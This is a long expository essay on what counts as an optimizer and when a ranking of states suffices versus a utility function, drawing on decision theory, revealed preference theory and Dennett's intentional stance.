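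Filan uses a bottle cap to show why interference matters. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one. The cap would therefore count as an optimizer under a definition that only requires some quantity to be much higher than it would be if the object were absent or did something random. Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one with a target. But Filan is uneasy about relying on simplicity and gives a second example. Filan could not earn money without a liver, so by the same definition the liver optimizes Filan's bank balance. The liver is too complicated for a short mechanical description to exclude it.

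We can deal with both cases by looking at what happens when the surroundings change. The cap keeps the water in if someone knocks the bottle over, but not if someone drills a hole in the side. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent cap with arms and a small factory, which could repair the hole and fight off anyone who tried to unscrew it. On this view, the two caps differ in the range of surroundings they can cope with. The liver would fail early, because it would go on processing blood exactly as before if its owner's employer stopped paying wages.

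Some very simple systems pass this test. The metal bar returns to an even temperature however often someone heats one end, and a ball returns to the bottom of its valley. Dovetail accepts that such systems optimize, and regards agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer. The test can also miss systems that optimize. A program could find √2 by deriving a formula for the slope of (x² − 2)² and solving for where the slope is zero. The program finds the minimum, but it has no running estimate to disturb, and changing a symbol halfway through would probably ruin the answer.

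Interfering with a process doesn't determine a whole ordering either, because a ball that keeps returning to the bottom of a valley fits every ordering that ranks the bottom highest.

### The choice of state space

To measure how narrowly a process confines a system, an observer must count the states the system could have been in, and the observer chooses what to count. One of Flint's readers showed how to abuse this choice with a lamp that nobody touches, so that it stays on or stays off. The observer adds twenty binary digits to the description of the lamp's state, and the update rule sets all of them to zero at every step. Any of 2,097,152 states then leads to one of two. The lamp appears to narrow its possible states by a factor of more than a million, although it does nothing.

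An observer can exclude invented digits by counting only variables that someone could physically change, but must still choose among the real ones. A program that keeps setting a variable to zero confines it to one value out of 256 if the computer stores it in eight binary digits, and to one out of about 18 billion billion if the computer uses 64. The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space, but suspected the answer would still depend on the observer's assumptions.

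Infinite spaces also require a choice of how to measure size. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* considers a program that takes any positive number and ends close to a square root. The short interval where it ends contains as many points as the whole range of positive numbers, because each point in one can be paired with exactly one point in the other. Calling the interval smaller therefore requires a measure such as length or a baseline distribution, which the update rule alone does not supply.

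### The system or the describer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness are never objective and show only how well a formal model fits the system being measured. Its main example is a score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). For each level of success a system could reach at some goal, this method takes the most random behaviour that reaches it. The system scores high if one of these behaviours predicts its actions much better than chance.

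A mouse that always takes the best route to a piece of cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But if the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so every mouse scores zero, whether or not it is looking for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, its route is again no evidence of its goal. A behavioural score therefore cannot detect a goal that the surroundings give the system no chance to act on, though it could detect the same goal in a different maze.

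Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and it may want to eat now or only to secure the food for later. An experimenter can separate some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. But two goals that differ only in a circumstance nobody has varied fit the mouse's behavior equally well, and the number of such circumstances is unlimited.

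Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lack the information, because they determine every answer a network gives, and running the network on both tasks could show which one it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used. They also allow that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

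Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices a reference frame, and hold that nothing in the system determines them.

An answer can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. The speed of a train depends on what one measures it against, but people who measure it against the track will agree. Once people have fixed a state space, an ordering and a list of disturbances, whether the system returns to the top of the ordering after each disturbance is a physical fact, and reading the system's source code does not change it. The predictive test is relative to a describer in a stronger sense, because its answer changes with what the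 describer knows and can compute. Yudkowsky says so and calls the conditions epistemic. Altair's calculation with coins also depends on the describer, through the prior probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence, but leaves the choice of a universal computer.

In a later review of the bottle cap essay, Filan describes agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system" and hopes for a definition that someone could check without running the system. Filan's example of such a fact is that gradient ascent improves its objective a little at every step. Gradient methods do not always do this, as training at the edge of stability shows.

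Reading a mechanism also takes some interpretation. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, prove that many physical systems carry out infinitely many computations, depending on how an observer translates their physical states into symbols. A computer's designers fix this translation in advance, but a scientist studying a brain or a cell has to infer or impose one. Interfering with the mechanism can narrow the options here too, as when someone retargets Flint's program from √2 to √3.

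A process's behaviour can also support a different ordering of states from the one its mechanism uses. Gradient descent on (x² − 2)² reaches √2 when it starts at 2 but stays at 0 when it starts there. An observer who saw only this behaviour would have reason to rank 2 above 0, although the program's formula gives both a value of 4.

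## When is a ranking too little, so that a utility function is needed?

Suppose a system can be in five states, ranked from worst to best as A, B, C, D and E, and is now in C. One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%. Another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. The ranking does not determine which action is better. Altair gave this example in a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel.

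Each action gives a prospect, a list of possible states with their probabilities. The usual way to compare prospects is to give each state a number, multiply each number by that state's probability, and add the results. Here are three sets of numbers that fit the ranking.

| A | B | C | D | E | 30% B, 70% D | 40% A, 60% E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
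| −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If the numbers are evenly spaced, the two actions tie. Raising the number for E then makes the second action better, and lowering the number for A makes the first better. The second action wins exactly when six times the gap between D and E is larger than the gap between B and D plus four times the gap between A and B. The ranking does not give the sizes of these gaps.

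Economists call information ordinal if it stays the same under every transformation of the numbers that preserves their order, and cardinal if it also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which changing one number, without changing the order of the outcomes, reverses which gamble has the higher expected value. An even chance of 2 or 4 has a higher expected value than an even chance of 0 or 5, but a lower one if the 5 becomes a 10.

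### Choices that need only the ranking

The ranking alone settles some choices. A 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B is better than a 60% chance of D and a 40% chance of B, whatever numbers one assigns to the states in keeping with the ranking. The first prospect stochastically dominates the second: its chance of reaching each rank or higher is never lower, and is higher for at least one rank. A prospect's expected value is the number for the worst state plus the sum of the gaps between neighbouring states, each multiplied by the chance of getting past it. The dominant prospect therefore has the higher expected value whatever the sizes of the gaps.

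Neither of Altair's prospects dominates the other. The first is more likely to end in B or higher (100% against 60%), and the second is more likely to end in E (60% against 0%). Dominance is only a partial order on prospects, even when the ranking of states is complete.

Comparing medians gives a complete ranking of prospects without a utility function, as *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) suggests. The median of the first prospect is D and the median of the second is E, so the second wins under every numbering. The economist Charles Manski proposed a more general rule in 1988, which *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes. The decision maker picks a quantile, such as the median or the 20th percentile, and compares prospects at that quantile. The second prospect loses to the first at any percentile up to the 40th,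 where it gives A, and wins at any higher percentile, where it gives E. Choosing a higher quantile therefore expresses a greater willingness to take risks.

Quantile rules can miss clear improvements. If a prospect gives a 70% chance of D, its median is D whether the other 30% leads to A or to B, so the median rule treats the two prospects as equally good even though one dominates the other. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare* (2025) describes Manski's remedy of breaking such ties by comparing a second quantile, then a third, and so on.

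The remedy leaves another problem unsolved. The median rule ranks a 51% chance of E and a 49% chance of A above getting D for certain, even if E is barely better than D and A is a catastrophe. Someone who wants to take account of how bad A is needs to know how large the gaps between the outcomes are.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utilities could be more than ordinal. *Preference*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains why. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit these choices just as well. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, showed that choices between gambles reveal more than a ranking.

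If we set the utility of A to 0 and the utility of E to 1, then, as in the comparison with entropy, the utility of D is the chance of E at which someone is indifferent between D for certain and a gamble between E and A. If that chance is 90%, D has a utility of 0.9. If the same method gives B a utility of 0.2, the expected utility of Altair's first prospect is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, compared with 0.6 for the second.

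This method assumes that the person ranks gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found which preferences make this assumption true. The encyclopedia's version of their result has four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are the two conditions for an ordering, applied to gambles as well as states. In the other two, X, Y and Z can be states or gambles.

- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
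- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, then a chance of Y and otherwise Z is at least as good as the same chance of X and otherwise Z.

The theorem states that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function ranks all gambles correctly by expected utility. (It also assumes that only the overall probabilities matter, so that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is as good as the equivalent single gamble. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom.)

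Continuity implies that some gamble between E and A is as good as D, and here it is the one with a 90% chance of E. Independence implies that replacing D with this gamble makes a prospect neither better nor worse, and the same holds for replacing B with a gamble that has a 20% chance of E. Altair's first prospect then becomes a gamble between E and A with a 69% chance of E. The second offers a 60% chance, so the first is better. The expected utility of a prospect is the chance of E in the equivalent gamble.

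The choice of 0 and 1 for A and E was arbitrary. If u is a suitable utility function, the suitable functions are exactly those of the form αu + β, where α is positive and β is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Since 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F, it is meaningless to call one day twice as warm as another, or to call E twice as good as D. But the gap between D and E is half the gap between A and B under every suitable utility function.

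A utility function can be seen as a compact way to write an ordering of prospects rather than states. An ordering of states is too little because it covers too few alternatives, but an ordering of prospects is enough to choose between them, even if no utility function represents it.

Often, no utility function represents how people actually order prospects. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous example of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

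| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because it removes the risk of getting nothing, but prefer L₃ to L₄, because they may well get nothing either way. The first preference requires 34u($2,400) to be greater than u($0) + 33u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both requirements, so these people violate independence, though their preferences can still be complete and transitive. Whether they are irrational is disputed.

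Continuity also has critics, since many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. According to the encyclopedia, though, the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

### Adding up many small comparisons

The sizes of gaps can matter even when nothing is uncertain, as they did when averaging errors changed which of two models had the lower loss. Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, find the same problem there. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B slightly improves the wording on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each change of wording 0.2, A is much better overall.

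Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred of the available models from comparisons between pairs of responses alone, however many it receives. Two developers could agree about every pair and still want different models, because one cares more about medical accuracy. Training methods commonly estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose one response over the other. But nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would choose one without dangerous medical advice, so this method would treat the two improvements as equally important.

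Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Predicting amounts favours the model trained on them, but the result shows that the amounts were more than noise. The theorem applies only to comparisons of single responses. A developer who could reliably compare whole models would not need the amounts, just as someone with a complete ordering of prospects doesn't need utilities to choose between them.

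### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky's score from *Measuring Optimization Power* uses no utilities. It needs only an ordering and the probabilities of states without optimization, called the baseline distribution. As a formula, the score for reaching state x is

−log₂ P(a state at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. For three fair coins ranked by number of heads, the scores are as follows.

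| Heads | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 |

The score changes with the baseline. If each coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, three heads are worth only 0.46 bits.

To score an action with an uncertain result, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the bits over the states it might lead to. Which of Altair's two prospects scores higher then depends on the baseline. If all five states have a baseline probability of 20%, the second prospect scores higher, with 1.39 bits to the first's 1.02. If the baseline is instead 50% for A, 10% each for B, C and D, and 20% for E, the second still scores 1.39, but the first scores 1.52. The bits assign a number to each state, and the baseline determines the gaps between those numbers. Because the bits measure how unusual it is to do so well, these gaps need not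 match anyone's utilities.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example where the two differ. It has three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline probability of one third.

| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| An even chance of the best or the worst | 2 | 0.79 |

The gamble scores more bits but has lower expected utility. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1, the bits would not change, but the gamble would be the better choice.

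Some readers of the essay also objected to the baseline. One complained, much as Filan had, that the score depends on how much the observer knows. Altair replied that the score measures how much optimization has occurred but does not define it, just as objects have lengths but are not defined as things that have length. Another reader was not persuaded, because length seems to be a fact about the object itself, while a baseline reflects someone's beliefs. This reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would score far more bits, though it is no harder to press. The baseline also has to depend on the surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The reader concluded that finding the right baseline is most of the problem of saying which tasks are difficult.

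### Can a measure in bits use utilities?

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a utility function might make it possible to measure how optimized a plan is, as well as how optimized its result is. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for such a measure. They first replaced the baseline probability of doing at least as well with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, measuring every utility from the worst outcome. In their example, this measure gives the sure middle outcome 0 bits and the gamble 0.40 bits, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

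The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. By MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, adding an outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility would move the score toward Yudkowsky's original one, although they say it would make the score arbitrarily low.

They also considered a proposal by John Wentworth that translates utilities into code lengths. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/q) bits for an outcome of probability q, so better outcomes have shorter descriptions. The sure middle outcome takes 1.64 bits to describe, and the gamble takes 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference between their expected utilities. The code lengths put the actions in the right order, but each is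 just a constant minus the outcome's utility, so doubling all the utilities would double the difference.

In a second essay, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out six requirements for a measure that depends on a baseline, an action's possible results and a utility function.

1. Small changes in any of these cause only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
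3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the corresponding average of their scores.

They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility on some choice of scale. The sixth requires the measure to be an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. The fifth requires these averages to rank all prospects as expected utility does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the numbers can differ from the utilities only in their zero and unit. The fourth sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility. The second and third prevent the unit from depending on how someone wrote the utilities down.

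One such measure divides the gain over the baseline by the difference between the best and worst utilities. In the example, the baseline's expected utility is 7/3, so the sure middle outcome scores 1/6 and the gamble scores −1/12. This order is correct, but the expected utilities already give it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something like Shannon's measure of information, which reveals things that are hard to see from probabilities directly, and they took the result as evidence against finding it this way.

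Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement. In Garrabrant's measure, an action's score is the size of the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would achieve at least the same expected utility. The size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The smallest change that matches the sure middle outcome gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, for a score of about 0.14 bits. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the score's size is that of the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the baseline. The gamble scores about −0.02 bits. This measure meets the other five requirements but doesn't assign a fixed number of bits to each outcome.

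One could also question the fifth requirement. A reader pointed out that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, even if it brings in less money. If optimization means achieving something difficult, the robbery might deserve the higher score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this reasonable, but replied that one may want to credit only useful results. A single number has trouble measuring both rarity, which Yudkowsky's bits measure, and value, which expected utility measures.

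### Trajectories and random processes

Bagiński (2024) argues that these difficulties count against defining optimization by an ordering at all. One difficulty is comparing trajectories. Suppose one process takes a system through D, D and D, and another takes it through A, E and E. The second is better by its last state and by its median state, but the first is better by its worst state. Averaging over the whole trajectory requires numbers, and the result depends on which numbers are used. If the states are evenly spaced from 0 for A to 4 for E, the first process averages 3 and the second about 2.67. If E is worth 6 instead, the second averages 4 and is better. Bagiński considers it an unjustified hack to simply number the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on.

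Chance causes a similar problem. Bagiński compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability with one that reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. Neither prospect dominates the other. Yudkowsky's bits can supply the missing numbers if the baseline is the behaviour of some reference agent, and one can then add up the bits over time. But optimizing then means maximizing a numerical reward. Bagiński doubts that a purely ordinal definition is of much use, since most real environments are unpredictable in practice.

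Altair replied that one never needs to combine the states along a trajectory, because only the later state counts. If an agent cares about having seen something, its memory of the experience is part of the later state, so the ordering can take it into account. This works only if the later state records the relevant past. Under the halving rule, 6 and 7 both lead to 3, so once the system is at 3, no ordering of states can rank a run that began at 7 above one that began at 6. The reply also leaves open when to evaluate the state. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.13 keeps alternating between a better and a worse estimate of √2, and which of them counts as the later state depends on when someone stops it.

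Altair holds that agents need utilities because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results, while optimization needs only an ordering. Gradient descent follows the slope, and natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out. Neither requires deciding how much better E is than D. Altair was not completely sure that these processes couldn't be described as calculating an expected utility, but had never needed that description to understand optimization. Dovetail's page *Values* also says that an agent with only a preference ordering could not judge its actions under uncertainty, although it treats an exact utility function as an idealization that most agents will lack.

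One reader suggested that even a rolling ball might have something like utilities. If it ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, these frequencies could serve as weights for the holes. But the reader saw that it would be circular to derive the weights from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure how well the ball optimizes. Altair added that a deterministic system follows a single trajectory, so it makes no sense to ask how often it does something.

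Altair and Bagiński are partly answering different questions. An ordering is enough to tell whether a particular trajectory has gone up. It is sometimes enough for a random process too, because the later distribution of states may dominate the earlier one. Comparing two random processes usually takes more than an ordering. A farmer who plants seeds from the heaviest pumpkins needs only a scale to make the crop heavier. But if a new variety might either double the harvest or fail completely, the farmer has to decide how bad having no pumpkins would be.

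## What makes an ordering a preference?

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives every optimization process a "preference ordering", whether or not it involves a mind. Altair objects in *Draft* that this phrase implies an agent whose mind represents the ordering, and regards such agents as only a special case. Altair agreed with a reader that a solar flare would probably count as an optimization process under Altair's definition, as a ball rolling into a basin does, but it would be much stranger to say that the flare prefers something.

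Yudkowsky's essay sometimes uses "preference" in its everyday sense. In one example, a switch will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows its current position. Forcing the switch to "save" halves the number of positions it could be in. By the second law of thermodynamics, this requires an increase in disorder somewhere else, such as a photon of waste heat sent into space. Yudkowsky remarks that we care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. But the calculation would give the same result if nobody cared about either, because it needs only an ordering that ranks states by the switch's position and treats states as equal if they differ only in the photon.

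Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists loss functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions. Treating them as equivalent doesn't affect the paper's argument. Its theorems show that certain ethical principles for comparing populations together produce a cycle, which no ordering can contain, whether it comes from a formula or a person. For other purposes, two differences matter. A utility function can specify how far apart states are, while an ordering only ranks them, and a preference, unlike a loss function, has to belong to someone.

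Dovetail distinguishes agents from rolling balls by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about changes. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair comments that the idea of trying mostly disappears when examined closely, and that defining it would take a lot of extra machinery. Philosophers and economists have long argued about the similar problem of what it takes to have a preference.

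### Preferences as attitudes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because, unlike a simple wish, they rank one alternative against another. They are subjective because they rank the alternatives as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything that affects the agent's choice apart from beliefs and practical constraints. Suppose Jill would enjoy an opera more than visiting her uncle, but visits him out of duty. The opera ranks higher by enjoyment, but she prefers the visit in Hausman's sense because her total evaluation includes duty.

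Completeness and transitivity require only that these evaluations form an ordering. Hausman points out that economists also link the ordering to the agent by assuming that agents never choose an option when they know of an available one they rank higher. The coin ordering has no such link, since its 28 comparisons do not involve an agent, knowledge or choices.

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's account and argues that preferences in economics need no explicit definition. An economist may be able to predict what shoppers buy without one, but deciding whether a chess program has preferences requires some account of what would count as having them.

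Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of an agent. They compare these states to electrons, which physicists accept because their best theories require them, even though nobody observes them directly.

1. The best theories of decision-making include relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
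2. A normal science treats whatever its best theories require as real, at least provisionally, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real. Critics can reject the third premise, or doubt the theories because real people often violate them. Dietrich and List answer that doubters would have to explain what evidence supports their doubt. Violations are evidence against particular theories, but newer, more psychological theories also include preferences and beliefs.

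An ordering can describe a real feature of a system without being the system's preference. Physicists treat energy as real, for example, and a ball's states can be ordered by their energy. But Dietrich and List identify preferences partly by their role in motivating an agent's actions, and energy does not motivate the ball to do anything.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. This approach is called revealed preference theory. Using only conditions on consumers' choices, Samuelson derived many of the standard restrictions on what they buy, and Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

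Within this approach, Dietrich and List distinguish the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. The first does not imply the second. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could study only choices and still think that they reveal something in the chooser's mind, as the term "revealed preference" suggests.

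Only the second claim, which philosophers call behaviourism, conflicts with mentalism. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes two common objections to behaviourism. The first is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would probably predict Sam's next meal wrongly. The second objection is that economists use preferences to explain choices. If a preference for the vegetarian dish is just the choice of that dish, it cannot have caused the choice.

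Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers the first objection by including the agent's beliefs in the description of the options. Sam's choice then reveals a preference for a spoonful of what Sam took to be avocado cream. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit the agent's beliefs about the options and to include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice. The preference is still a pattern of choice.

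Beck objects that the features that would change an agent's choice are exactly the ones the agent's preferences depend on, so this method uses information about preferences without calling it that. The objection shows that behaviourists and mentalists would collect the same information when they describe options, but not that behaviourists need more than choices to collect it. For example, one can find out that Sam avoids wasabi by labelling the bowls correctly and watching which one Sam chooses, without knowing what Sam dislikes about wasabi.

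Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the second objection by rejecting the view of explanation it assumes. On a unificationist view, a theory explains events by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. "Sam dislikes hot food" could then explain a particular refusal of wasabi by connecting it with refusals of chilli and mustard, even if the sentence only summarizes what Sam does. This reply will not satisfy anyone who wants to know what in Sam produces the refusals.

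Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also argues against the mentalist alternative. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most days because it tastes better, but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. A consistent ordering of this person's options must distinguish "tea before a meeting" from "tea on a quiet day". People rarely form attitudes to such finely described options. On a quiet day, the person wants the taste of coffee and doesn't think about meetings. If the preferences in decision theory were attitudes to such options, people would seldom have them.

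Beck replies that the preference could be the whole process that leads to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including parts the person is not aware of. On this functionalist view, a state counts as a preference because of what it does, whatever it is made of. An observer who has seen only quiet days might conclude that the person ranks coffee above tea in all circumstances. That ranking correctly summarizes the observed choices but is false as a claim about the process that produced them. Beck therefore concludes that mentalist preferences contain information that patterns of choice lack.

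The example works against behaviourists who count only choices people have made. Most behaviourists also count choices people would make, including the choice of tea before a meeting. Hausman objects that this version gives up behaviourism, because a disposition to choose tea if one believes a meeting is coming is already a mental state.

Counting possible choices also leaves out some apparent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferences between the outcomes of a lottery, which are real although nobody can choose the outcome. Hausman gives the example of an election, where no voter chooses the winner but voters' preferences about who wins help explain how they vote. A behaviourist could ask which winner a voter would pick if the voter alone decided. But that choice never arises, and it seems more natural to say that the voter would pick a candidate because of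 an existing preference.

### The argument from shared axioms

Economists and decision theorists often call a total and transitive relation a "preference relation". One could argue from this that every loss function has preferences, because the ranking it induces satisfies the axioms of preference, and whatever satisfies those axioms is a preference.

The argument may seem too easy because it covers only the ranking, not choices. Revealed preference theory allows a stronger version. Call a set of available options a menu, and let a chooser pick one or more options from each menu, with multiple picks meaning a tie. A standard axiom requires that if the chooser ever picks x from a menu containing y, then whenever the chooser picks y from a menu containing x, the chooser also picks x.

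The axiom rules out most patterns of choice. With three options, there are three menus of two and one menu of three. A chooser can respond to each pair in three ways and to the menu of three in seven, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible patterns. Only 13 of them satisfy the axiom, one for each ordering of the three options.

But any rule that minimizes a fixed loss function L satisfies it. If the rule picks x from a menu that contains y, then L(x) ≤ L(y). If it picks y from another menu that contains x, then L(y) ≤ L(x). The two losses are therefore equal, so x also has the lowest loss in the second menu and the rule picks it too.

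Suppose the teacher who sorted coin results for a worksheet builds a machine to do the job. The machine takes any selection of the eight results and returns those with the most heads. Its choices from all 255 possible selections are consistent, and they match those of the gambler who wins a dollar for each head. As Dietrich and List note, choices that are consistent in this way fit exactly one ordering, so an observer could recover all 28 comparisons from either the machine or the gambler. Consistency is therefore not enough to distinguish a preference from a sorting rule.

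Transitivity is not a reliable sign that an ordering is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the last. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so considers them equally good, but much prefers the first cup to the last. This violates transitivity, because if each cup is as good as the next, the first should be as good as the last. An instrument that measures sugar would rank all thousand cups transitively, even though it has no preference among them.

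The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. If so, a relation must be transitive to be a preference. But transitivity is not enough, since "longer than" is transitive and is not a preference.

Behaviourists have two good replies. One is to accept that the machine has preferences. In economics "preference" is a technical term, and applying it to a machine does not imply that the machine wants anything. The theory then covers firms, animals and machines as well as people, however their choices come about. Beck answers that functionalist theories can be this general too, since they also leave open what carries out the process. Hausman accepts a related point from the philosopher Francesco Guala, who treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and argues that committees, animals and robots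 can have them.

The other reply is to widen the range of options. The gambler and the machine make the same choices among the eight coin results, but they differ on other options. Between HHH with no prize and TTT with a prize of three dollars, the gambler would take TTT and the machine would still return HHH. The gambler's choices also respond to being tired and to hearing that the coins are fake. A preference might then be a pattern that fits into a much wider body of choices, and the machine's ordering would not count as one because it is isolated.

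This second reply explains most of the difference between the gambler and the machine. It also locates the disagreement between behaviourists and mentalists in the case of a machine that would make the same choice as the gambler from every possible menu. A behaviourist would say that this machine has the gambler's preferences. A functionalist might agree if it had internal states that played the same roles as the gambler's. Someone who thinks that preferring requires feeling or caring might deny it even then. The axioms cannot settle the matter, because the machine and the gambler make the same choices and so either both satisfy the axioms or both violate them.

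Dietrich and List think that the question matters most when no ordering fits a person's choices. In an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one from a bowl that also holds a large and a small one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ordering of apples fits both choices, because the first ranks medium above small and the second ranks small above medium. Both choices still make sense, because the guest is politely avoiding the largest apple on offer.

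A machine that always picked the second-largest apple would make the same choices, so these choices do not show politeness either. The two choices become consistent if the options are described more fully, so that "the small apple when a large one is available" and "the small apple when it isn't" are different options. However, if an option's description can always include the other items on the menu, no pattern of choices can be inconsistent, and the axiom is as empty as an ordering made up to fit a single trajectory. To find out whether the guest is polite, Dietrich and List would look beyond the two choices to other evidence, such as what the guest says and how the guest behaves in other situations.

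### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between mentalism and behaviourism. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, so that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires means being a system for which this last method reliably predicts a wide variety of behaviour.

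Dennett rejects describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is in the best possible place, because the description predicts nothing that we could not already predict without it. But a player who has no idea how a chess program works can predict that it will get its king out of danger, and the best way to make such predictions is to ask what someone who wanted to win would do.

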